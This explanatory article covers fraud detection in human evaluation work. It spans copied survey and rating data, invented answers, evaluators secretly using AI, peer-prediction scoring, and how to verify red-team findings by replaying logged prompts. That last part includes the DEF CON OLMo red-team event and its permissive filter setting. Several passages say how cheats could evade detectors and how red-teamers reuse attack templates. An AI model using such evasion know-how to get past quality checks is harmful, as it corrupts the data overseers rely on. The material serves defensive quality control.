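Robbins responded to Pew in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He called the 85 percent cutoff "not a magic number" and said it suited the kinds of surveys he and Kuriakose had analysed. He also stressed that the program only flags data for investigation, and accepted that investigation might clear the data in Pew's religious survey.

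Robbins cited problems that the program had already caught. One international project discovered that it had published the wrong data file, and the Arab Barometer, which he directs, identified a small set of fabricated interviews in one country. These cases show that the program can find real problems, but they don't show how many honest surveys it flags for each one.

Robbins also described a test that needs no fixed cutoff. In the simulations, the maximum matches followed a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, used for extreme values. A survey should be checked further if its maximum matches depart from this curve, for example with a second bump near 100 percent. The test could still flag honest data, because a small group of very like-minded people might also produce such a bump.

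The most useful later evidence comes from *How to Get Better Survey Data More Efficiently* (Cohen and Warner, 2020, *Political Analysis*). Cohen and Warner obtained 13,253 interviews from nine countries in the AmericasBarometer, a public opinion survey. The project had published 12,320 of them and cancelled the other 933 because of poor quality. They used 141 checks to train statistical models to predict which interviews the project had cancelled, and measured how much each check helped.

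The maximum percentage match ranked ninth. A simpler version, which recorded only whether an interview was in the top tenth of matches for its country and year, ranked sixteenth. Both did better than most of the checks in use, including many that required someone to listen to recordings.

This supports the measure more than the threshold, since neither version used the 85 percent cutoff. It also doesn't show that the measure finds fabrication, because the project cancelled interviews for other reasons, such as an interviewer failing to read out the consent form. The results may be partly circular, since the match score was one of the project's quality checks. Cohen and Warner reply that staff often decided with fewer than ten checks available, and that the project added some checks only after making its decisions.

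The two sides ended up closer than their first statements suggest. In *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion*, Pew's president, Dimock, called the one-in-five claim untrue but said that Pew would welcome a version of the test that allowed for the features of each survey. Blasius and Sausen take a step in that direction by counting the answers on which each pair of records differs (the Hamming distance) and looking for pairs that are unusually close compared with all the other pairs in the same data. Pew's evidence shows that an 85 percent match doesn't prove fabrication, but a pair of records that is much more alike than any other pair still needs an explanation.

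### Why ratings need a different comparison

Near-duplicates are even less surprising in ratings than in surveys. Survey respondents answer questions about themselves, so their answers should differ, but evaluators often judge the same items and should agree on the clear ones. If two evaluators each give the usual answer to 95 percent of yes/no items, they will agree on about 90 percent of them without any copying. A developer who applied the 85 percent rule would therefore wrongly flag most of its best evaluators.

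Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two evaluators work independently and each get five of 100 clear items wrong. If every item were equally easy to get wrong, the chance that they would share at least four of those mistakes is about 6 in a million. But some items are misleading, and honest evaluators tend to get the same ones wrong. If all the mistakes come from the same ten misleading items, the chance of sharing at least four rises to about 1 in 10. A developer therefore needs to know how many other people made the same mistakes in order to interpret them.

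The same is true of rare choices that aren't mistakes. If an evaluator picks options on three items that only 2 percent of her colleagues choose each time, the chance that a particular colleague would independently pick the same three is 8 in a million. That assumes the two are no more alike than any other pair. Two chemists who both notice a subtle error in a chemistry answer, for example, would share a rare but correct choice.

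### Testing each pair of evaluators

A developer can allow for the difficulty of the items as follows:

1. For each item that both people rated, find the share of other evaluators who chose each option.
2. Square these shares and add them to get the chance that two independent evaluators would agree. An item that splits 95 to 5 gives 0.905, and one that splits 60 to 40 gives 0.52.
3. Add these chances across all the items to get the expected number of matches.
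4. Subtract the expected number from the actual number and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Repeat the calculation for the hard items alone, then look separately at shared mistakes and rare choices.

If *eᵢ* is the chance of agreement on item *i* and *M* is the actual number of matches, the score in step 4 is:

*z* = (*M* − Σ*eᵢ*) / √(Σ*eᵢ*(1 − *eᵢ*))

Suppose everyone on a project rates the same 100 items. Evaluators split 95 to 5 on the 80 clear items and 60 to 40 on the 20 hard ones. Two honest evaluators should agree on about 83 items, and nearly a third of honest pairs will agree on 85 or more. The table compares two pairs that each agree on 92 items.

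| | Matches on 80 clear items | Matches on 20 hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for an honest pair | 72.4 | 10.4 | 82.8 |
| Anna and Ben | 79 | 13 | 92 |
| Carla and Dan | 72 | 20 | 92 |

Both pairs have a *z* of 2.7, but they look very different once the developer separates the clear items from the hard ones. Anna and Ben are probably just careful, since they agree on nearly every clear item and disagree on a normal number of hard ones. Carla and Dan agree no more than usual on the clear items but never disagree on a hard one, which would happen with an independent pair about once in 480,000 times. One of them may be doing the clear items independently and copying the hard ones.

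The developer also has to allow for the number of pairs. With 200 evaluators there are 19,900 pairs, so about 70 honest pairs would agree on 92 or more items by chance. The expected number agreeing on all 20 hard items is only about 0.04. Coincidence is therefore a weak explanation for a score like Carla and Dan's, though shared training or expertise might still account for it.

As with Pew's religious groups, evaluators who trained together or speak the same dialect may agree more than the whole workforce would suggest, but the calculation assumes that everyone draws on the same range of opinions. The developer can check this by comparing pairs with similar backgrounds who couldn't have copied each other, such as people who worked in different months and couldn't see earlier ratings. If those pairs also agree on nearly all the hard items, copying isn't needed to explain the result.

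The method needs many items that several people have rated, which many projects don't have. If only two people rate each item, there are no other ratings to use in judging how hard it was. A developer could solve this by mixing the same 50 or 100 items into everyone's work, ideally including many on which evaluators tend to disagree. Each person should get these items in a different order, to make copying harder.

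A high score means that two sets of ratings are too similar, but it doesn't show who copied whom. Unlike most survey files, a platform's log records which rating arrived first, so it can rule out copying in one direction. Both people may still have copied from a third person, or one person may have been using both accounts.

### Copied comments

Written comments contain far more detail than scores, so copying them leaves more evidence. A search for copied text usually starts by comparing short word sequences. A program puts each comment in lower case, removes punctuation and lists every run of, say, three consecutive words. For each pair of comments, it then divides the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across the two, a measure called Jaccard similarity.

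The comment "The answer gives the right dose but never warns about kidney disease" contains ten three-word sequences. If someone copies it and changes "kidney" to "liver", eight of the ten stay the same. Together the two comments contain 12 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 8/12, or 67 percent. Most pairs of independently written comments this long would share few sequences or none.

A developer with 100,000 comments would have about 5 billion pairs to compare. It can avoid most of this work by making an index of which comments contain each sequence, leaving out very common ones such as "the answer is", and comparing only comments that share a sequence in the index.

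This search fails if the copier rewrites the sentence. "It states the correct amount but omits the risk for people with kidney problems" means much the same as the original but shares no three-word sequence with it. To find rewritten comments, the developer can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this for two lists **a** and **b**:

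cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. No standard score separates copied from independent text, because scores depend on the embedding model and the subject.

Comparing embeddings also flags a lot of honest work. If an answer leaves out a warning about kidney disease, every careful evaluator should mention it, so their comments ought to have similar meanings. Shared wording is better evidence of copying, especially if it includes the same typing error or false claim about the answer. Two evaluators who give their work to the same AI model may also submit similar comments without seeing each other's.

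Comments with similar meanings are more suspicious when one evaluator wrote them about different items. If she makes the same detailed criticism of a tax calculation and a poem, it probably doesn't fit both. A reviewer can settle many of these cases by reading the comment alongside the answer. If the evaluator criticizes the third paragraph of a two-paragraph answer, that is strong evidence that she wrote the comment for a different answer or never read this one.

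### Templates

Evaluators and red-teamers often have good reasons to repeat themselves. A project's guidelines may require every evaluator to begin with "Response A is better because". A red-teamer may use the same fictional scene to ask a model about 50 dangerous subjects, so that any difference in the model's responses comes from the subject and not the scene. An unadjusted text search would flag both the required wording and the reused scene.

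The developer should remove any wording it supplied before comparing the comments. It can find other templates by looking for long word sequences that recur throughout one person's work. A person's own stock phrases are harmless if the reasons that follow them fit the items. A reviewer could read 20 of the comments and check, for example, whether every response said to "cite a reliable source" actually cites one.

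Red-team prompts that share most of their text are separate attacks only if the part that changes makes a difference to the test. A set of 50 prompts that puts a different risk into the same scene each time covers 50 risks, while a set that changes only the character's name repeats one attack 50 times. The repeats may still be useful for estimating how often the attack works, and submitting them is honest if the red-teamer describes them as repeats. It is falsification if she knows the rules require separate attacks and reports the repeats as 50 separate attacks.

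The reported outputs can help distinguish the two. Models often refuse different requests in nearly the same words, so matching refusals are weak evidence of copying. A long story that appears word for word under two different prompts is harder to explain, and the developer should check the log to see whether the model produced it twice.

Matching prompts from two red-teamers call for more caution, since both may have adapted an attack posted online or found the same weakness independently. Copying is more likely if the later prompt repeats an accidental feature of the earlier one, such as a misspelled name or a leftover instruction from another task, and the red-teamer who submitted it could have seen the original.

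If a developer pays the same amount for every successful prompt, red-teamers have an incentive to change a few words and submit the same prompt again. The developer could instead group similar prompts before paying, pay in full for the first in each group, and pay a smaller agreed amount for variations it wants tested. Red-teamers would then have less reason to hide that they used a template, and the developer would have a more accurate count of the different attacks it has found.

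## Invented answers and answers written by AI

A duplicate search can't find answers that someone made up from scratch, because there is no original to match. But realistic answers are hard to invent, because the person has to guess how people answer each question and how answers to different questions are related. In *Automated Quality Control for Mobile Data Collection*, Birnbaum, DeRenzi and colleagues asked community health workers in Tanzania to fill in forms about imaginary households. The workers reported a recent case of diarrhoea in 35 percent of the imaginary households, compared with 5 percent in real interviews.

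### The traces of invention

In *How to Catch a Falsifier*, Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022) assume that falsifiers want to save time and avoid attention. Falsifiers choose the middle of a scale because an extreme answer might contradict an earlier one. They rarely leave a multiple-choice question blank, but they avoid "other, please specify" because it requires writing. They also tend to report that the interview went very well, and they round income or working hours less often than real respondents do.

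Schwanhäuser and her co-authors tested 32 such indicators on a 2016 survey of refugees in Germany, in which three of the 98 interviewers were known falsifiers. Twenty-seven of the indicators pointed in the expected direction. The table shows how strongly some of them correlated with the combination that best separated falsifiers from honest interviewers.

| Sign of falsification in personal interviews | Correlation |
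|---|---|
| Many middle answers on seven-point scales | 0.37 |
| Similar answers throughout a block of questions | 0.33 |
| Very positive reports of how the interview went | 0.27 |
| Short interviews | 0.21 |
| Few extreme answers on seven-point scales | 0.20 |
| Few "other" answers | 0.08 |
| Few missing answers | 0.01 |

In this survey, avoiding extreme answers and varying answers too little were useful signs of fabrication, while "other" and missing answers hardly helped. There were only three falsifiers, so the ranking of these signs could easily be different in another survey.

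Correlations between invented answers can also be too weak or too strong. If a falsifier makes up each answer separately, answers that normally go together, such as age and retirement, will be only weakly related. But if she imagines a typical student or homemaker and answers as that person would, the relationships may be too strong. *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?* (2021) warns that such stereotypes can create statistically significant correlations that don't exist in the population.

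The same could happen with ratings. Suppose evaluators score each answer for accuracy and overall quality, and the two scores usually have a correlation of 0.6. The correlation will be about 0 for someone who enters random scores, and 1 for someone who enters the same number for both. A developer should look for correlations that are unusually low or high. The developer can't use this method if evaluators only click on the better of two answers, because there is no scale, no "other" option and no second score.

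### Combining the signs

In *A statistical approach to detect interviewer falsification of survey data*, Bredl, Winker and Kötschau (2012) used cluster analysis to combine several indicators for 13 interviewers, four of whom had falsified their work. They reported in an earlier version of the study that the method identified the falsifiers with high probability and did better than a single indicator.

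Cluster analysis treats each interviewer's indicators as coordinates. After putting the indicators on a common scale, the researcher calculates the distance between every two interviewers. If *xⱼₖ* is interviewer *j*'s value on indicator *k*, the distance between interviewers *j* and *l* is:

*d* = √Σ(*xⱼₖ* − *xₗₖ*)²

A program starts with every interviewer in a separate group and repeatedly merges groups that are close together. Ward's linkage is one rule for choosing which groups to merge, and it keeps the differences within groups as small as possible. Single linkage merges the groups with the closest neighbouring members, which leaves unusual interviewers on their own. The program doesn't label any group as dishonest, so the researcher must decide how many groups to keep and which of them looks suspicious.

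Schwanhäuser and colleagues compared both rules with a simpler method that adds up the standardised indicators and flags anyone whose total is far above average. Hood and Bushery used a similar method with four indicators.

| Method | Falsifiers caught, out of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ward's linkage, four groups | 3 | 2 |
| Single linkage | 3 | 3 |
| Total at least 1.75 or 2 standard deviations above average | 3 | 2 |
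| Total at least 2.25 standard deviations above average | 1 | 2 |

Three falsifiers are too few to establish a detection rate, even though these results look excellent apart from the last row. A method that misses 63 percent of falsifiers would still catch all three about 5 percent of the time. The threshold also matters a great deal. At 2.25 standard deviations, the method misses the two falsifiers who submitted 335 of the 351 suspect personal interviews. Schwanhäuser and colleagues report a 40 percent miss rate at this threshold, but two out of three is 67 percent.

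They also report accuracy, the share of all interviewers whom a method classifies correctly. At the strictest threshold it is 95.9 percent, which is lower than the 96.9 percent that would result from flagging nobody.

The two honest interviewers whom every method flagged had each completed fewer than five interviews, so a few unusual respondents could have skewed their averages. For the same reason, a developer should wait until an evaluator has done a reasonable amount of work before comparing her with others. Sorting people into too few groups can also cause false alarms. With two groups, Ward's linkage divided the interviewers 68 to 30, so even if the smaller group contained all three falsifiers, it would also have contained 27 honest people.

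Most of the falsified interviews in the German survey were complete inventions. De Haas and Winker (2016) note that earlier research had shown that cluster analysis works when a large share of an interviewer's interviews are entirely fake. They extend the method to interviewers who make up only some of the answers in each interview.

### Learning from fakes made to order

Birnbaum and colleagues had more fakes because they paid 25 health workers to "pretend they were a client", which produced 529 invented forms. They compared these with 317 forms that 15 workers had completed in closely supervised interviews.

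They first trained standard machine-learning programs on labelled examples. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the best program caught about 65 percent of the fake forms, or 55 percent without using completion time. Identifying dishonest workers was easier, because the program could use all of a worker's forms. Even without completion times, two of the programs caught 80 percent of these workers while flagging fewer than 10 percent of the honest ones.

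A developer without labelled examples of fake answers can look for people whose answers have an unusual distribution. For each question, Birnbaum and colleagues calculated the share of each worker's answers that went to each option, then took the median share across workers. They added up how far each worker's shares were from these medians and divided the result by the median total across workers.

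Suppose the median shares on a project are 40 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 20 percent for "tie". An evaluator with shares of 20, 20 and 60 percent differs by 20, 20 and 40 points, or 80 in total. If the median total is 16, her score is 80/16 = 5, so she is five times as far from the median shares as the median evaluator.

At a 10 percent false positive rate, this method caught about 80 percent of the fabricating workers when they were one-sixth of the group, and 70 percent when they were half of it. Medians help because a few extreme workers can't move them much. But the method can't detect someone whose invented answers happen to have the usual distribution, such as an evaluator who enters A, B and "tie" at random in the normal proportions.

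Error rates may be higher in real audits. The honest workers interviewed mothers at a central location, while the others sat in a room inventing households, so some of the differences between their forms may come from the setting. The workers who invented forms also had no reason to hide the fabrication.

### Benford's law

Benford's law gives the share of numbers that should begin with each digit *d*:

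*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Benford's law predicts that about 30 percent of numbers will begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The law fits many quantities that range from small to very large, such as incomes, and people who invent numbers often fail to reproduce the pattern. In the German refugee survey, it was moderately useful for detecting fabricated personal interviews but did not help with household interviews.

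Benford's law rarely fits ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, no score can begin with 6, 7, 8 or 9. On a scale from 0 to 100, most honest scores may fall between 70 and 95, so few will begin with 1. On either scale, a departure from Benford's law would mostly reflect how the scale works, not whether someone invented the scores.

### Hidden test items

Suppose a developer gives each evaluator 20 hidden test items, in which they choose the better of two answers, and requires at least 16 correct choices. The table shows how many evaluators would pass.

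| How the evaluator works | Correct on each item | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every answer | 95% | 99.7% |
| Reads half and clicks at random on the rest | 72.5% | 32% |
| Clicks at random on everything | 50% | 0.6% |
| Submits the choices of an AI model that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 99.7% |

The test catches nearly everyone who clicks at random, but it can't distinguish an honest evaluator from someone who submits a competent model's answers. Raising the pass mark won't help, because it affects both equally. The problem arises because developers need to be sure of the correct answers, so they tend to choose clear cases, which a good model is also likely to get right.

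A developer could instead use items that people usually get right and a particular model usually gets wrong. If honest evaluators are right on 90 percent of these items and the model on 20 percent, a test requiring at least six correct answers out of ten would fail about one honest person in 600 and more than 99 percent of those who submit the model's answers. But these items are hard to find, and finding them requires trustworthy human answers. They also stop working when evaluators switch to another model or the model's maker improves it.

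### Contractors who use AI

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which says a project can have more than 10,000 contractors. One of the three said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

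Some contractors review other people's work for signs of AI use. Their instructions read, "Do not use GPTZero or any other AI detection tool. They are not reliable." Reviewers also must not use AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repetitive words, very fast work, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and they have to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They must not tell evaluators what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

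Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Mercor didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

Cox's account is good evidence that undisclosed AI use happens and that people lose work over it, but it doesn't show how reliably reviewers recognise AI-written answers. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, "usually the answer is yes." The examples may be obvious, or reviewers may be too quick to suspect AI, and nobody can tell which without knowing who wrote them. Some signs, such as em dashes, are also easy to remove.

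A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one. Hidden test items should reveal this, since someone who does both will be right less than half the time.

### How common is undisclosed AI use?

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from a 2023 study by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West of people summarising text on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites their result as up to 40 percent. This figure is a poor guide to evaluators in 2026. The rate could be lower among evaluators who only have to click, since AI saves them less effort than it saves people writing summaries, but it could also be higher because models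 have improved and more people use them. Neither Mercor nor the contractors who spoke to Cox gave a rate for current projects.

A developer could estimate how many of its ratings come from AI by asking a random group of evaluators to work under supervision without access to it. Suppose the supervised evaluators choose the same answer as a particular model on 72 percent of items, while people who submit that model's answers match it on 90 percent. If the unsupervised evaluators match it on 76 percent, the formula for correcting an imperfect check gives (76 − 72) / (90 − 72), so AI produced about 22 percent of their ratings. This assumes that supervision doesn't change how honest people judge the items and that everyone who uses AI uses a similar model. The estimate doesn't identify which evaluators used AI.

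### Why AI-text detectors help so little

Zhang and colleagues describe three main approaches to detecting AI-written text. The first looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some developers add when their model generates text. The second measures features such as how predictable the wording is. The third uses models trained on examples of human and AI writing. All three generally need a good deal of text, but an evaluator's comment may be only a sentence or two.

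Detectors that treat predictable wording as a sign of AI may be unfair to people writing in a second language, who may use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, AI wrote 100, native speakers wrote 450 and second-language writers wrote 450. If a detector flags 90 percent of the AI comments, 2 percent of the native speakers' comments and 10 percent of the second-language writers' comments, it wrongly flags 9 comments by native speakers and 45 by second-language writers.

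The detector will flag 90 AI comments and 54 honest ones, and 45 of those 54 will be by second-language writers. These error rates are illustrative, but they show why developers need to test a detector on their own evaluators' writing. The average error rate could be low even if the rate for one group is much higher.

Even a perfect text detector couldn't show whether a person or an AI model made the judgement. An evaluator may read both answers, choose one, and ask an AI model to correct the grammar in her explanation. Another may let the model choose and then explain its choice in her own words. A detector would flag the first explanation and pass the second, although only the second evaluator submitted an AI model's judgement. Some projects permit AI help with wording, but Cox's account suggests that the OpenAI projects don't.

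A text detector can't check a label that has no comment, so the developer can only look for patterns across many labels by comparing them with labels from other people and AI models.

### What two people share beyond the AI's answers

Zhang and colleagues do this with a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict each other's when nobody knows the correct answers. They build on correlated agreement, which takes how often two people agree on the same item and subtracts how often one person's answer to an item matches the other's answer to a different item. Someone who calls everything harmless scores zero, because her answers match other people's just as often on different items as on the same one.

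Correlated agreement works badly when several people submit answers from the same AI model, because their answers really do predict each other. So Zhang and colleagues measure only what two people share beyond what an AI model's answers would predict:

1. The developer asks an AI model to label the items, then groups the items by the label it gave.
2. Within a group, the developer picks an item that the evaluator rated and a randomly chosen colleague who also rated it. If their answers agree, the evaluator gains a point.
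3. It picks another item from the same group that the colleague rated. If the evaluator's answer to the first item agrees with the colleague's answer to this one, she loses a point.
4. The developer repeats this for the evaluator's other items, averages the results in each group, and weights each group by its share of the items.

With more than two possible labels, two answers count as agreeing if that combination appears on the same item more often than chance would predict. If *Z* is the AI model's label and *k* is one of its possible values, the expected score is:

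*S* = Σₖ *P*(*Z* = *k*) × [*P*(agree on the same item | *k*) − *P*(agree on different items | *k*)]

### A small example

Suppose the evaluators Elena and Farid each label the same 200 AI answers "harmful" or "fine", and the developer's model classifies 100 of them as harmful. Of those 100, Elena and Farid both label 64 "harmful" and 20 "fine". They disagree on the other 16, with each of them labeling a different eight "harmful".

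They therefore agree on 84 percent of these items. Each says "harmful" 72 percent of the time, so their answers to different items would agree 60 percent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), which is 24 percentage points lower. If the results for the other 100 items are a mirror image, their overall score is 0.24.

Grace and Hugo paste every item into the model that the developer uses. The model's answers vary a little each time, so Grace and Hugo each get the developer's label on 90 percent of items, with random differences on the rest. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of items in each group. But Grace's answer to one item also matches Hugo's answer to a different item in the same group 82 percent of the time, so their score is zero.

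| Pair | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Score after grouping by the AI's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena and Farid | 84% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Grace and Hugo | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |

The first two measures hardly distinguish the pairs, but the third does. Elena and Farid often disagree with the model on the same items, perhaps because it misclassifies fiction as a real threat. Grace and Hugo have nothing in common beyond the model.

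In practice, a model's answers tend to vary on the same ambiguous items rather than purely at random, so Grace and Hugo may get the same unusual answer. If they agree on 88 percent of items instead of 82, their score will be 0.06.

### When the method works

Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that the method works under two different assumptions. The stronger one is that once the developer knows its own model's label, an AI answer submitted by a cheat reveals almost nothing more about the correct answer or about another cheat's AI answer. In that case, no form of cheating can score much better than honest work.

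The weaker assumption is that, after accounting for the developer's AI labels, two honest people's answers have more in common than those of two AI users, or of an AI user and an honest person. This is enough to protect against what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which someone answers some items honestly and submits random or AI answers for the rest.

They tested these assumptions on two sets of human ratings. In the first, five workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the second, two ordinary evaluators and two experts compared each of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled every item three times.

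The stronger assumption failed even when all three sets of labels came from one model, because the first set didn't account for everything the other two had in common. The weaker assumption generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheats. The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons of AI answers, where two sets of its labels had more in common beyond what a third set accounted for (0.256) than two people's ratings did (0.225).

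### How well it finds cheats

Nobody knew which of the original evaluators had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20 percent of the evaluators submitted a model's labels, up to 20 percent answered at random, and up to 20 percent gave the most common label on nine-tenths of the items and guessed on the rest.

The table shows the chance that each method gives a randomly chosen original evaluator a better score than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AI users all submit GPT-4's labels. In the worst tenth of trials, each method's result fell below the number in brackets. Expectation-maximisation is a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each person's error rates.

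| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximisation | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Comparisons of AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |

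The conditional score is only slightly better than correlated agreement for the social media comments, but much better for comparing AI answers, the task most like an AI evaluator's ordinary work. On that task, the older methods sometimes ranked cheaters above honest people.

The method did well on this task even though GPT-4 broke the weaker assumption. This is likely because AI users were at most a fifth of the evaluators, so the developer mostly compared them with people who weren't using AI. If most evaluators used AI, the developer would mostly compare AI users with each other, and they might outscore honest people.

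The older methods can do better when few people use AI or each uses a different model, because AI users then stand out. A developer doesn't need AI labels for every item, since labels for half of them were enough to beat correlated agreement in all but one of the task and model combinations that Zhang and colleagues tried.

A result of 0.85 is still too weak to justify an accusation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 evaluators are cheating, and both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5 percent of honest evaluators would flag 45 of them and about 43 of the cheaters. The method could help a developer choose whose work to examine, but about half of the people it flagged would be innocent.

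### What it can't detect

**Occasional AI use** lowers the score only a little. If Elena used AI for a fifth of her items and did the rest honestly, her expected score against honest colleagues would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19. With 200 items and one comparison per item, the standard error is about 0.04, so chance could easily explain the difference.

An evaluator can defeat the method by combining her own judgement with an AI model's, for example by answering "harmful" if either judgement is "harmful". Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two people who do this score higher than they would by reporting their own opinions. The researchers consider this unrealistic for someone trying to save effort, since she still has to do the work. But an evaluator could also do it without planning to cheat, if she reads the answers and then lets a model's confident output change her mind.

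An unfamiliar model is harder to detect because the developer's labels account for less of what that model's users have in common. A developer that doesn't know which model people are using can calculate the score with several likely models and keep the lowest score. This also lowers honest people's scores, and the developer may still miss a model it didn't try.

**Copying from colleagues** can produce a high score. If Farid copies Elena's honest answers, the two agree on every item, including those the developer's model gets wrong. The developer has to use the tests for copied ratings to detect the copying.

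The method also depends on human judgement being better than the model's, or at least being what the developer wants to measure. If a model is better at chemistry than the evaluators, any agreement among them that its answers don't explain may come from a common misconception, and the method would reward them for it. Zhang and colleagues tested only older models, so their results don't show how well the method would detect people using the best models of 2026.

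Zhang and colleagues also suggest a version for written reviews. An AI model scores each review on a list of questions, such as how critical it is of the paper's originality, which turns the review into a list of numbers. The developer does the same for an AI-written review of the same work. If **u** is the AI review's list, scaled to length 1, the developer removes the part of a person's list **x** that points in the same direction:

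**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **u**)**u**

It then uses cosine similarity to compare what remains of two people's reviews. An evaluator who used AI only to improve her wording should keep her score, because her opinions would still be her own. But the mathematical guarantees don't apply to this version, and Zhang and colleagues call it a preliminary step that needs larger tests.

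## Verifying red-team findings

Most methods for checking ratings depend on several people judging the same items. Red-teamers rarely do identical work, so a developer has less to compare. But the developer can usually replay a finding by running the reported input again on the same version of the system.

A red-team report can make up to four separate claims:

- a particular input produced a particular failure,
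- it does so at a certain rate, such as eight times in ten,
- nobody had reported the failure before, and
- a search of a certain length found nothing else.

Replay can test whether a reported failure happens and how often. The developer has to compare the failure with earlier reports to find out whether it is new, and needs a record of the attempts to find out whether a search took place. A report may contain both true and false claims. For example, a red-teamer might see a real failure once and write that it happens every time.

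### What a replay needs

A model's output depends on much more than the last prompt. The table lists what a checker needs to know to replay a finding, and how a genuine finding could fail to reproduce without each item.

| What to record | How a genuine finding could fail without it |
|---|---|
| Every message in the conversation, in order | The failure depended on something earlier in the conversation |
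| The exact version of the model | The developer has updated the model without announcing it |
| The system instructions, which the developer adds before the user's first message | Someone has since reworded them |
| Settings, including filters and how random the model's word choices are | A new filter blocks the output, or the replay uses a less random setting |
| Any tools the model used, and what they returned | A web page that the model read has changed |
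| The time and the account | The developer was testing a change on some users, or the model remembered earlier chats |
| The number of attempts, including those without a failure | One lucky output looks like a reliable failure |

Red-teaming has no settled standard for what a report should contain. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, cite earlier research showing that the lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards undermines red-teaming.

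The best evidence is a log on the developer's server that the red-teamer can't edit. If the log contains the reported output, the failure happened, even if nobody can reproduce it later. If the log contains nothing similar, and the red-teamer could only have reached the system through a logged account, she probably invented the finding. Before concluding that, the developer should check that the log isn't missing other work from the same day.

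In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. As McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues explain in *To Err is AI* (2024), the event's software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't exaggerate a weakness by submitting only the failures. Judges who spot-checked the data still found several reports whose arguments contradicted it. Those participants may have misread their results rather than lied, but the judges couldn't have checked their claims without the log.

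The event also shows why settings matter when replaying findings. While processing reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's filter, a separate model called WildGuard, was more permissive than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. Anyone who replayed the findings with the stricter setting could have failed to reproduce genuine failures and suspected honest people of inventing them.

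A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking one. Even a genuine screenshot usually leaves out the model's version, its system instructions and the number of attempts, and it may leave out earlier messages that explain the output. A transcript that the red-teamer pastes into a report has the same problems.

More technical evidence can also be fake. In May 2025, someone sent a report of a security flaw to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, the report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But it described a function that didn't exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said he wasted far too much time on the report.

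### The statistics of replay

A model's output is partly random, so the same input may cause a failure on one run and not on the next. If a failure occurs at rate *r*, the chance that it appears in none of *n* reruns is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A real failure with a 5 percent rate therefore has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns.

| Real failure rate | Chance of not seeing it in 20 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
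|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The number of reruns should depend on what the red-teamer claimed. Five reruns are enough to test a claim that something happens at least half the time, but a developer that reruns every finding 20 times will reject most real failures that occur 1 percent of the time. These failures can still matter, because a product with millions of users will produce them constantly.

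Suppose a red-teamer reports eight failures in ten runs, and the checker then sees none in ten. Fisher's exact test shows how often chance would produce such a difference if nothing had changed. There were eight failures in 20 runs altogether. If they were equally likely to fall on any of the runs, the chance that all eight would be among the red-teamer's ten is:

C(10, 8) × C(10, 0) / C(20, 8) = 45 / 125,970

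The probability is about 1 in 2,800, or 1 in 1,400 if the test also counts an equally large difference in the other direction, so chance is a poor explanation. Chance would be a much better explanation if the red-teamer had reported only three failures in ten, because all three would fall among her runs about 11 percent of the time.

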